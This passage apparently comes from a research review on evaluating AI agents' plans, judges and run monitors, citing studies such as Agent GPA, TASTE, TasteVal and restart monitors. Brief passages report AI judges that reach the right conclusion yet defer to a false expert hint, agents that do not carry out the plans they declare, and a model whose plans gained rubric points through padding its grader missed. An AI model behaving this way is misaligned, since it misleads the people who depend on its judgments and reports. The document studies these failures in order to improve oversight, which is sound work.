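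AI judges can be swayed by a false hint even when they have tools to check the evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let judges run code and query databases, then told them falsely that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without the hint. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion, and then sided with the supposed expert. So, as with human raters, it is better to hide earlier reviewers' opinions and the run's outcome from an AI judge.

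### Checking a judge before relying on it

A judge that flags everything will catch every fault, so the share of faults it catches means little by itself. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk and compared each altered run with its original:

$$\Delta = \text{share of altered runs flagged} - \text{share of their originals flagged}$$

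A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, so its $\Delta$ was about zero. A 14-billion-parameter judge that checked every step had a $\Delta$ of +0.83. When Mohammadi showed this judge the same steps but asked only about the agent's final reply, it missed many faults it had caught before. The test should therefore use the exact prompt that the judge will have in practice.

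Similar changes can test for the other errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes padding a good run with extra steps to see whether the judge prefers the longer version.

| Change | What a reliable judge should do |
|---|---|
| Pad a good run with useless steps | Rate it no higher |
| Make the agent's comments more confident, with the same actions | Give the same verdict |
| Add a note with a false expert opinion | Give the same verdict |
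| Reverse the order of two runs | Prefer the same run |

A judge can pass all of these and still be unable to assess a plan. Testing that requires pairs of runs in which every step is sensible and only the approach differs, with each approach's success rate measured over many runs. The bug example suggests one such test, though nobody seems to have tried it. The judge would see the first few steps of both plans, the number of steps each part takes, and a limit of 30 steps. It should prefer the test script. If only the limit changes, to 19 steps, it should prefer reading the modules, because the script would no longer help in time. A judge that gives the same answer both times is responding to how the plan looks.

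The test set should also include successful runs on the same tasks as the failures, not marked as successes, and a person should read any that the judge flags. Ten such controls are enough to identify a judge that wrongly flags eight of them, but a judge that flags none could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 31%. If it flags none of 100, the upper limit falls to 3.6%. Even that may be too high if faults are rare. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty and the 14-billion-parameter judge wrongly flagged 3.6% of the good ones, only 55% of its alarms would be right.

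## Reviewing a plan before it is carried out

If an agent writes its plan down, a reviewer can judge the strategy before the agent acts on it. Even for a run of several hundred steps, the plan may be only a page long, so the reviewer can read all of it. Fixing a mistake at this stage means changing a few sentences instead of repeating the run. Since the outcome isn't known yet, it can't bias the reviewer's judgment.

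Developers who use coding agents give similar reasons for reviewing a plan first. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviews the plan before the agent does a lot of work and uses a lot of tokens on it. Anthropic explains in its training material that changing course at this stage only means editing a document. Some developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) build a plan with several agents and use their disagreements to find gaps.

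Before a plan is carried out, the reviewer can't see how the environment will respond. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed a software practitioner whose agent had proposed a dependency that a network constraint made impossible. The constraint was documented deep in another team's wiki, and nothing in the plan pointed to it.

The agent can recover some of this evidence by exploring before it plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a "plan mode" in the coding agent Claude Code, where Claude reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. Exploring still leaves some questions open. In the example of the bug in one of 12 modules, the code might suggest that the modules can run separately, but the agent would have to try it to be sure.

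### Judging a plan without its outcome

The agent writes its plan before it changes anything. The reviewer gets the user's request, the list of tools, the budget and whatever the agent had read by then, and records a verdict before seeing any of the execution. The verdict should depend only on what was known when the agent wrote the plan.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, Agent GPA (for "goal, plan, action"), that divides the assessment of a run among several AI judges. One of them rates only the plan, from 0 to 3. It receives the record of the whole run, without repeated messages, and looks for sections labelled as plans. If there are none, it may infer the plan from the agent's planning notes or to-do list. If it still can't find a plan, it must report that. It may not use what the agent did later to fill gaps in the plan.

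The judge then checks whether the plan chooses suitable tools that exist, whether it avoids looking up information the agent already has, and whether the steps are clear, necessary and feasible. The prompt forbids the judge to mention the agent's actions, the tool results, the final answer or whether the agent followed the plan.

The rules differ for a revised plan, where the judge may read the errors and results that came before the revision, because the agent knew about them by then. The judge identifies what triggered the change, decides whether that justified a new plan, and checks whether the new plan deals with the problem. As an example of a fault, the prompt describes an "updated" plan that is identical to the original even though the agent had already failed at the first two steps.

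Cutting the record where the plan ends is safer than telling a judge to ignore the execution, since knowing the outcome may sway the judge, as false hints do. The cut should also remove any later revision of the plan, since a revision suggests that the first plan failed.

Jia and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 59 runs by a research agent. One person scored each run and another checked the scores. On a three-level scale, the judge agreed with the human score in 69.5% of runs. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.50, the lowest of the six judges they tested.

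They also counted how many known errors the judge found. Annotators had marked 281 errors in these runs but attributed only 14 to the quality of the plan. The judge caught 10 of the 14 and gave the right location for 8. Its precision was 0.37, so about 17 of its 27 flags did not match an error the annotators had attributed to the plan. Jia and colleagues noticed that the annotators had missed some real errors, so the true precision may be higher. All these figures are rough because there were only 14 cases.

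The plan judge was also the least consistent of the six when it scored the same runs five times (Krippendorff's alpha 0.63). An automatic search for a better prompt raised alpha to 0.81, mainly by making the scoring rules more detailed. This makes the scores more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate.

A bigger weakness for judging strategy is that the criteria don't mention a limit on steps, a result that should end the approach, or a fallback. Plan A, which is to read the 12 modules one by one, is clear, logical and feasible with the tools provided, so it could easily score 3.

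### Questions that expose a poor plan

Five questions cover most of what is missing. The table applies them to plan A and plan B for an agent that has 30 steps. In plan B, the agent writes a test script that can check half of the remaining modules at once.

| Question | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan divide the task along its real dependencies? | Yes. The fix depends on finding the bug, and the modules can be read in any order. | Only partly. Everything depends on the modules running separately, and no step checks this. |
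| Does the cheapest informative test come first? | No. A read takes 4 steps and usually rules out one module. | No. The agent writes the whole script before testing that assumption. |
| Is there a budget for each part, and does the total fit? | No. Reading every module and fixing the bug takes up to 53 steps. | Yes. It takes at most 6 + 12 + 5 = 23 steps. |
| What result would end the approach? | None is given. It should be one fruitless read. | None is given. It should be evidence that the modules can't run separately. |
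| What is the fallback? | Switching to plan B, if enough steps remain. | Reading the modules one by one. |

The budget is enough to rule out plan A, because reading every module would take more than 30 steps. It also determines the stopping point. After one fruitless read, the agent has 26 steps left and can still switch to plan B, but after two it has 22, which may be one too few for plan B.

For the second question, one can measure how much a test is expected to reveal. If a yes-or-no test has probability $p$ of coming out "yes", its expected information in bits is

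$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Reading one of 12 modules takes 4 steps and gives $H(1/12) = 0.41$ bits of information, or 0.10 bits per step. Testing half of the modules takes 3 steps and gives 1 bit, or 0.33 bits per step. Counting the six steps of writing the script towards the first test lowers this to 0.11 bits per step, hardly more than reading. The script is worthwhile because the agent can reuse it, which a reviewer would miss by comparing only the first test in each plan.

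The questions also improve plan B. Suppose the agent can find out in one step whether the modules run separately, and let $q$ be the probability that they do. If they don't and the agent discovers this only after writing the script, it can still read only four modules. If it checks first, it has 29 steps left, enough for six modules. The chances of success are

$$P_{\text{without check}} = q + (1-q)\cdot\frac{4}{12}, \qquad P_{\text{with check}} = q + (1-q)\cdot\frac{6}{12}$$

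Plan A succeeds half the time. Without the check, plan B is better than plan A only if $q$ is above 1/4. Adding the check makes plan B at least as good as plan A for every value of $q$, and the revised plan still fits the budget at 24 steps. So the reviewer can recommend it without knowing whether the modules can run separately.

All of this depends on roughly correct step estimates, so the reviewer should ask where they came from. Felder and colleagues designed a plan format that makes this easier. The agent has to list its important assumptions and give the evidence for each, such as a particular file. If it has no evidence from the code, it must link the assumption to a later test or state what happens if the assumption is false. The plan also lists which sources the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach.

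Such a detailed review isn't worth the effort for every task. Some of the practitioners interviewed sent small changes straight to the agent, because planning could slow them down.

### Grading research plans with rubrics

General questions can't cover everything a good plan in a specialised field needs. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, took more specific criteria from published research. They wanted to train a model to write research plans, and grading the plans by running every proposed experiment would have been impractical.

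For each paper, a language model extracted up to three research goals, each with a rubric of 15 requirements that a valid plan must meet. The model had to avoid trivial details and numerical results that nobody could have predicted. A second model cut each rubric to ten items and picked the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning part of the training set contained 6,872 goals.

To grade a plan, a model takes each rubric item, finds the part of the plan that deals with it, and checks that part against seven general guidelines:

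- It handles everything the item asks for.
- It is specific and detailed.
- It has no overlooked flaws.
- It gives a good reason for the approach.
- It is efficient in cost and effort.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation. The score is the share of satisfied items, so a plan that satisfies seven of ten gets 0.7. The model writing the plan never sees the rubric. Longer plans tend to satisfy more items, so plans over 750 words receive a penalty.

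In one example, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some rubric items repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements the goal doesn't mention, including trial and error and a rule for when to stop making changes. The stopping rule is something a reviewer of strategy should look for. But the trial-and-error requirement probably reflects how the original researchers solved the problem, so a good plan that uses a different method could lose a point, a risk that reference solutions share.

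Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. They covered 100 goals, with three experts per goal, and spent 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, and the average score was 7.89 out of 10 for the trained model's plans, up from 7.31 for the original's. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

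The results for individual criteria were more mixed:

| Criterion | Trained model preferred |
|---|---:|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Sound investigation | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless steps or complexity | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but also more wasteful, even though efficiency was one of the guidelines. Goel and colleagues trace this to the grader, a copy of the original model. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while a stronger model rated them as less efficient. A reviewer using a rubric should probably score efficiency separately, because otherwise a plan can gain points by adding something for every item on the rubric.

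Nobody carried out the plans, so the 70% measures what experts expected to be useful. AI graders were unreliable on individual plans. When three frontier models graded with the same guidelines as the experts, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.30. That level of agreement can be enough to compare two models over 100 goals, but not to decide whether to approve a single plan.

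### When users edit the plan

Many agents now let the user change a plan before work starts. In Claude Code, the user can approve the plan, ask for changes or edit the text directly. It is less clear whether this improves results.

The largest study is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them. Independently of this, about half could correct the agent's actions during the run.

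Editing helped with one flawed plan. The user wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and this agent could perform only one action per step. The task always failed without editing and succeeded in 10–13% of cases with it, so most people still didn't repair the plan. The flaw was partly one of format, which the tutorial had explained but ordinary users might never think about.

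Editing also made the good plans worse. All three started with the top quality score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing. In an alarm-setting task, editing lowered the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent carried out the plan alone, and from 89% to 82% when people could also correct its actions. The editors were crowdworkers using a new interface and a model that is weak by current standards, so experts editing plans in their own field might well do better.

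People who could edit the plans didn't judge them better overall either. For the three flawed plans, only 3–27% of participants, depending on the task and group, judged correctly whether the plan could be trusted. Those who could edit also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans, while their general trust in the agent didn't change significantly. He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people because they looked orderly and covered most of the request.

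In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit, but with simulated users. Their system shows the plan as a list of steps that the user can edit and must accept. They tested it on 162 questions that require web search and other tools. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% when a second model played a user who had a human-written plan for each question.

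This gain can't all be credited to reviewing the plan. The simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck, which happened in 10% of tasks, and supplied the final answer in the 18% where the agent gave none. Those answers alone could account for most of the improvement. The simulated user also had information that a real user would often lack.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system. The participants often edited the plan, usually to add personal preferences. Showing users a plan is useful for this because the agent can't know everything they want. For example, a plan to buy a laptop charger on Amazon may be reasonable, but the user may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Adding such preferences takes a different skill from noticing that a search will run out of steps.

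The study by Felder and colleagues is closer to professional practice. Sixteen people with software engineering experience each reviewed two plans for new features in an unfamiliar program. They used the structured format for one and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other. With the structured format, more of their requests were about what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control and more ready to accept the plan, but they took longer to review it.

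Reviewers may feel more in control without catching more mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though for checking finished work instead of plans. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Reviews can also become a formality. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another skipped part of a plan and later lost 30 minutes during deployment. Engineers using HULA, an earlier system that required them to approve a plan before coding began, approved 82% of the plans.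 They may have approved so many because the plans were good or because they didn't read them closely.

The structured format is meant to prevent this by treating every assumption as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it. This saves clicks, but a reviewer who skims would accept a false assumption without noticing. It might be safer to ask the reviewer for one written answer, such as which result would make them stop the run. Someone who hasn't understood the plan would find that hard to answer.

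## Whether plan reviews predict results

The experts in the study by Goel and colleagues preferred the trained model's research plans, but nobody carried those plans out. Plan reviews are useful only if the plans reviewers favour tend to produce better results. Few studies test this, because doing so requires carrying out the plans, including the ones reviewers disliked.

### Research ideas before and after execution

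In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24. Reviewers had scored the ideas as written proposals in an earlier study.

Each researcher named some preferred topics, received a random idea on one of those topics, and spent about 100 hours on it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether a person or a model had supplied the idea. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

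| Measure | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell by 1.0 point for novelty, 1.8 for excitement, 1.9 for effectiveness and 2.0 overall. All four drops were significantly larger than those for the experts' ideas. The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards, although the final difference is not statistically significant when each project counts once. The early scores were also poor predictors of how individual ideas would score later. The correlation between the two was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for the excitement of the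 model's ideas.

Before the experiments were run, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and rarely looked closely at the experimental design. Once they had a paper to read, they noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual measures of success, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalise. Some of these faults were probably visible in the proposal, so reviewers might have caught them earlier with better review questions. Only the experiment could show whether a new prompt would beat a simple one.

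Reviewers also gave credit for work that was unlikely to happen. In one of the model's ideas, native speakers of several languages would rate the outputs, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. Removing those six did not change the main result, so unrealistic budgets explain only a small part of the fall.

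The later scores are opinions too, though the reviewers had results to base them on. The ideas came from one narrow field and one old model, so the size of the gap may be different today. Reviewers should still be careful when comparing plans from different sources, because the reviewers here were much too optimistic about one source and roughly right about the other.

A smaller comparison found a similar result. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) gave a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing an idea that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite of it. In ten pairs the judge, reading only the final text, rated the rewrite higher. Letting the judge look up related literature did not prevent this. Nobody tested the rewrites, so some may have been better, but the judge's only evidence for that was the wording.

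### TASTE, a test of agreement with experts

In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the model had to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

Getting reliable answers was hard. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the others. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion:

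| Judgments included | Agreement |
|---|---:|
| All judgments before discussion | 53% |
| All judgments after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Agreement rose clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers had discussed and then marked as strongly confident. These judgments supplied 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited each proposal to ten pairs. Estimated agreement was 77% on the resulting 92 pairs and 83% on the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

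The 77% agreement rate therefore applies to cases where one expert is sure and sees a large difference between the proposals. On an ordinary pair, experts agreed about as often as they would by chance. Recordings of their discussions suggest that 23% of the disagreements arose because the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21% they valued importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment could settle a disagreement about how well a technique works, but not one about how important the problem is.

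The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% to nearly 60%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the strongest models of the time on general agent tests.

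Models may misjudge proposals partly because they reward them for answering the prompt. Each proposal responded to a prompt describing a research problem, and the instructions said not to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, but its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A plan reviewer could make the same mistake by favouring the plan that repeats the user's request most completely.

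TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could score well by sharing the experts' errors and lose points for picking the more productive project. This is a serious concern because expert reviewers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ideas had clear preferences that the results did not support once the ideas were carried out.

### TasteVal, where the choices have results

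In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) judged choices of experiments by their results. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the results. The Researcher uses the report to design the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

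The Coder was always Claude Opus 4.8, and it wasn't told whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Researchers could not run experiments themselves, so two who asked for the same experiment should get the same result, apart from chance. Any lasting difference between Researchers must therefore come from what they asked for and what they concluded from the results. In the study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, a different person carried out each idea, so a low score could reflect a bad idea or a poor implementation.

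In the bug example, a tester could give the same agent plan A in some runs and plan B in others. Any difference in success that persisted across runs would be due to the plan, but the result would apply only to that agent. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise warn that their results depend on the Coder.

They recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. To compare a model with it, take the lower of the two final scores, $s$, and find how many hours of processor time each side needed to reach it:

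$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finished with a lower score, which the expert had passed after 2.8 hours, the multiplier is 2.8/40 = 0.07. That was the average for o1, an early reasoning model. The overall figure is a geometric mean, taken first over the six runs of each task and then over the tasks.

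Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so on average it needed less than half the experimental compute of the best human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, including the Coder, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

Separating the two roles does not seem to have distorted the results. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder.

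The efficient Researchers were not better at everything. The people with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The models mostly combined or tuned known methods well, which is a real but limited strategic skill.

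### Why a model can choose well and judge badly

The results of TASTE and TasteVal seem to conflict, even for the same model. Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, but its multiplier on four of the TasteVal tasks was 1.12, about level with the best human attempts.

One difference is that a Researcher in TasteVal can make a mediocre first choice, see the result within hours and try something else, while a judge of proposals gets one look and no results. To test how much this feedback matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on those four tasks. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the falls are not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Even without scores, Opus 5 had some feedback, since it could run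 experiments and build its own tests.

The two tests also involve different tasks. TasteVal supplies the problem and a number to improve, while in TASTE the judge must weigh whether the problem is worth solving, which even experts often disagree about. A model could be good at TasteVal's task and bad at TASTE's. It could also be a better judge than its TASTE results suggest if some of the experts' preferences were wrong.

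Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly. For each of 1,173 experiments, they gave models its description and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, then asked them to predict its score. They measured error relative to how much scores in that run usually changed. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and unavoidable randomness would leave an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two figures. So models can forecast the result of a plan to some extent when they know how similar attempts turned out.

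For ordinary plan reviews, this suggests giving the reviewer the results of earlier attempts and asking for a short trial when the reviewer is unsure, such as the one-step check of whether the modules can run separately.

### When the agent does not follow its plan

A reviewer might judge a plan correctly and still fail to predict the result, because the agent doesn't follow the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, from September 2026, measured the quality of agents' plans, how closely the agents followed them, and whether the agents succeeded. It tested three open models on household tasks in a text simulation, web tasks and software repair.

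In the ordinary setup, the agent wrote a plan, the harness added it to the agent's context, and the agent then chose one action at a time. In the other setups, the harness made the agent follow a fixed plan, revise the rest of the plan after each step, divide the task into subgoals for separate workers, or try several plans and keep the best result. A small model, Gemma 4, scored the plans from 0 to 3 with a version of the Agent GPA rubric. The table gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the household tasks.

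| How the agent used its plan | Plan quality | Share of plan completed | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan in context, ordinary loop | 2.84 | – | 48% |
| Fixed plan | 2.75 | 87% | 55% |
| Plan revised after each step | 2.84 | 100% | 64% |
| Subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 81% | 85% |
| Several plans, best result kept | 2.53 | 100% | 91% |

The setup whose plans scored highest for quality solved the fewest tasks, and the setup whose plans scored lowest solved the most. This comparison is partly unfair because an agent that tries several plans gets several chances. But even among plans of the same type, the correlation between quality score and success was 0.18 or less, which means the score accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in success.

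This means that a high score from a judge like this one is almost no evidence that the run will succeed. Plan quality may still matter. Most plans scored close to 3, which left little difference for the judge to detect, and a stronger judge might have found faults that this one missed.

Completing the plan did not reliably predict success either. Agents that revised the plan after each step completed all of it, yet failed more than a third of the tasks. The agents with separate workers left about a fifth of their plans undone and solved many more tasks.

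In the ordinary loop, agents often did not follow their plans. On the household tasks, software repair and one of the two sets of web tasks, they carried out the declared steps in order in only 12–45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On the other set of web tasks, they did so in 42–68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), who agreed with each other about as much (0.35).

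Having a plan in context made little difference to success. Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the success rate ranged from 2.4 percentage points lower to 4.4 points higher than with no plan. Enforcing the plan helped more. For DeepSeek on software repair, the success rate was 38% with no plan, 36% with a plan in context, and 44% when the harness enforced the plan by dividing the work into subgoals.

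A simple model shows how quality and adherence combine. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent follows the plan, $p$ its chance of success if it does, and $d$ its chance if it works in its usual way. Then the plan changes the chance of success by

$$a\,p + (1-a)\,d - d = a\,(p - d)$$

Suppose the agent would normally read the modules one by one and succeed half the time. If the modules can run separately, plan B always works, so it raises the chance of success by 0.5 if the agent always follows it, by 0.125 if the agent follows it a quarter of the time, and not at all if the agent ignores it. If the modules can't run separately, plan B works only a third of the time, so it lowers the chance of success by 1/6 if the agent always follows it and has no effect if the agent ignores it. The formula leaves out cases where the agent follows a plan only partway, such as writing a working script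 and never using it, which can be worse than following the plan fully or ignoring it.

*From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 software repair runs by one programming agent with four models and eight variations of its plan. The standard plan raised the success rate, and periodically reminding the agent of the plan raised it further. With a poor plan, the agent succeeded less often than with no plan. Developers should therefore have some evidence that a plan is better than what the agent would do anyway before making the agent follow it more closely.

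### Testing a plan reviewer

A developer can check a reviewer, human or AI, with a small experiment based on these studies. The reviewer sees two plans for the same task, says which is better, and estimates how often each would succeed. The developer then gives each plan to the same agent several times, with the same budget, and checks the record to see whether the agent followed it. The sample has to include plans the reviewer would have rejected, because a developer who runs only approved plans can't find out whether the reviewer rejected good ones.

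About 50 pairs of plans with a clear winner are usually enough to distinguish a reviewer who is right 70% of the time from one who is guessing. At five runs per plan, that takes 500 runs, which is practical for short tasks but not for runs that last days. The developer should also run the agent without a plan, since a reviewer who reliably picks the better of two plans may still approve plans that make the agent perform worse than it would with none.

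## Deciding when a run should change course, restart or stop

A plan that passed review can still go badly once the agent starts work. The agent or its supervisor can then continue, switch to another approach while keeping what the agent has learned, start again from scratch, or stop. Poor prospects alone don't justify changing course, because the alternatives may be worse.

### Comparing the options

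Let $V(h_t)$ be the prefix value after $t$ steps, which is the agent's chance of success if it continues. With a budget of $B$ steps, let $S(h_t)$ be its chance if it switches to the best other approach, and $R(B-t)$ the chance that a fresh run succeeds in the steps that are left. The agent should continue while

$$V(h_t) \ge \max\{S(h_t),\; R(B-t)\}$$

A run should stop if even the best option isn't worth its cost. For example, if success is worth $10 to the user and the remaining steps under the best option would cost $2, the run should stop if that option's chance of success is below 20%.

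The table applies the rule to an agent that has 30 steps to fix a bug in one of 12 modules and has started reading the modules one by one (plan A). Switching to plan B means writing a test script for the modules that remain. If the agent starts afresh, it forgets which modules it has ruled out and is equally likely to pick either plan. The figures assume that the modules can run separately and that the agent never guesses where the bug is.

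| Fruitless reads | Steps left | Keep reading | Switch to plan B | Fresh start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 26 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

After two fruitless reads, the agent no longer has enough steps left to complete plan B in the worst case. It still has time for three rounds of tests, which are enough to locate the bug in 6 of the 10 remaining modules, so switching is better than reading on. After three fruitless reads, it should keep reading.

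Between the first and second reads, the agent's chance of success on its current plan falls only from 0.45 to 0.40, while the value of switching falls from 1 to 0.60. Someone who watched only the current plan would notice nothing unusual when the decision mattered most.

### What a well-timed restart is worth

Shen and colleagues applied this comparison to fresh starts in their failed software-repair runs. They estimated $R$ from the agent's eight ordinary attempts at each task, as the share that succeeded within the number of steps left. The restart point is the first step at which $R$ exceeds the prefix value by at least 0.10. They then calculated how often a random run on these tasks would succeed under different rules:

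| When the agent restarts | Expected success |
|---|---:|
| Never | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| At the largest drop in prefix value | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Where an AI judge marked the first mistake | 0.36–0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 |

Restarting runs at the step the judges marked as a mistake did worse than never restarting, for two reasons. In failed runs, the judges often marked a late step or found no mistake. Even in successful runs, the newest judges usually marked a mistake, and each needless restart would replace a success with a new attempt that might fail.

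Shen and colleagues also tested actual restarts. Thirty of the 47 failed runs had a restart point, on average at step 7, and the agent made eight fresh attempts for each, using the remaining steps. These 240 attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The predicted rate was 45%, which was probably too high because the method selects points where a fresh start happens to look good. The 26% may be slightly too low for the same reason.

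The gain from 0.44 to 0.57 assumes that nobody restarts a run that would have succeeded, and it relies on curves that are impractical to measure during ordinary work. It is best read as an estimate of how much a very good monitor would help this agent. For the weaker agent tested, restarting at the measured point added only 5 percentage points, because a fresh start was also unlikely to succeed.

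### Seeing trouble in time

A practical monitor has to judge a run from what has happened so far. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 terminal runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run was already lost, meaning past the point after which the agent never corrected course. Given only the task's name, the monitor recognised 18.2% of the lost runs, and adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. When it raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but the median warning time was zero, and it flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failed runs before they were lost.

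Giving the monitor the user's requirements helped most when the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share of cases it caught from 3% to 22%. The rate hardly changed (38% and 42%) for problems with the environment, which were visible in the agent's behaviour. A monitor of strategy therefore needs the user's full request as well as the record of the run.

A monitor can also be trained on past runs. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (0.6 billion parameters) to predict whether a software-repair run would fail. Its input is the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. It was trained to predict both the final result and how many of the tests for the fix the code would pass at that point. It raises an alarm only after several warning signs, and it ignores its predictions from the first 20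 steps because they are noisy.

The developer chooses how many good runs the monitor may interrupt. When Wang and colleagues let it stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it caught 30.5% of failing runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of all tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. With a limit of 25%, the monitor caught 68.3% of failing runs and saved 49.0% of tokens. It also worked on models whose runs it had not been trained on, though less well on Gemini 3 Flash, where it caught 22.7% of failing runs at the 5% limit and 44.8% at the 25% limit.

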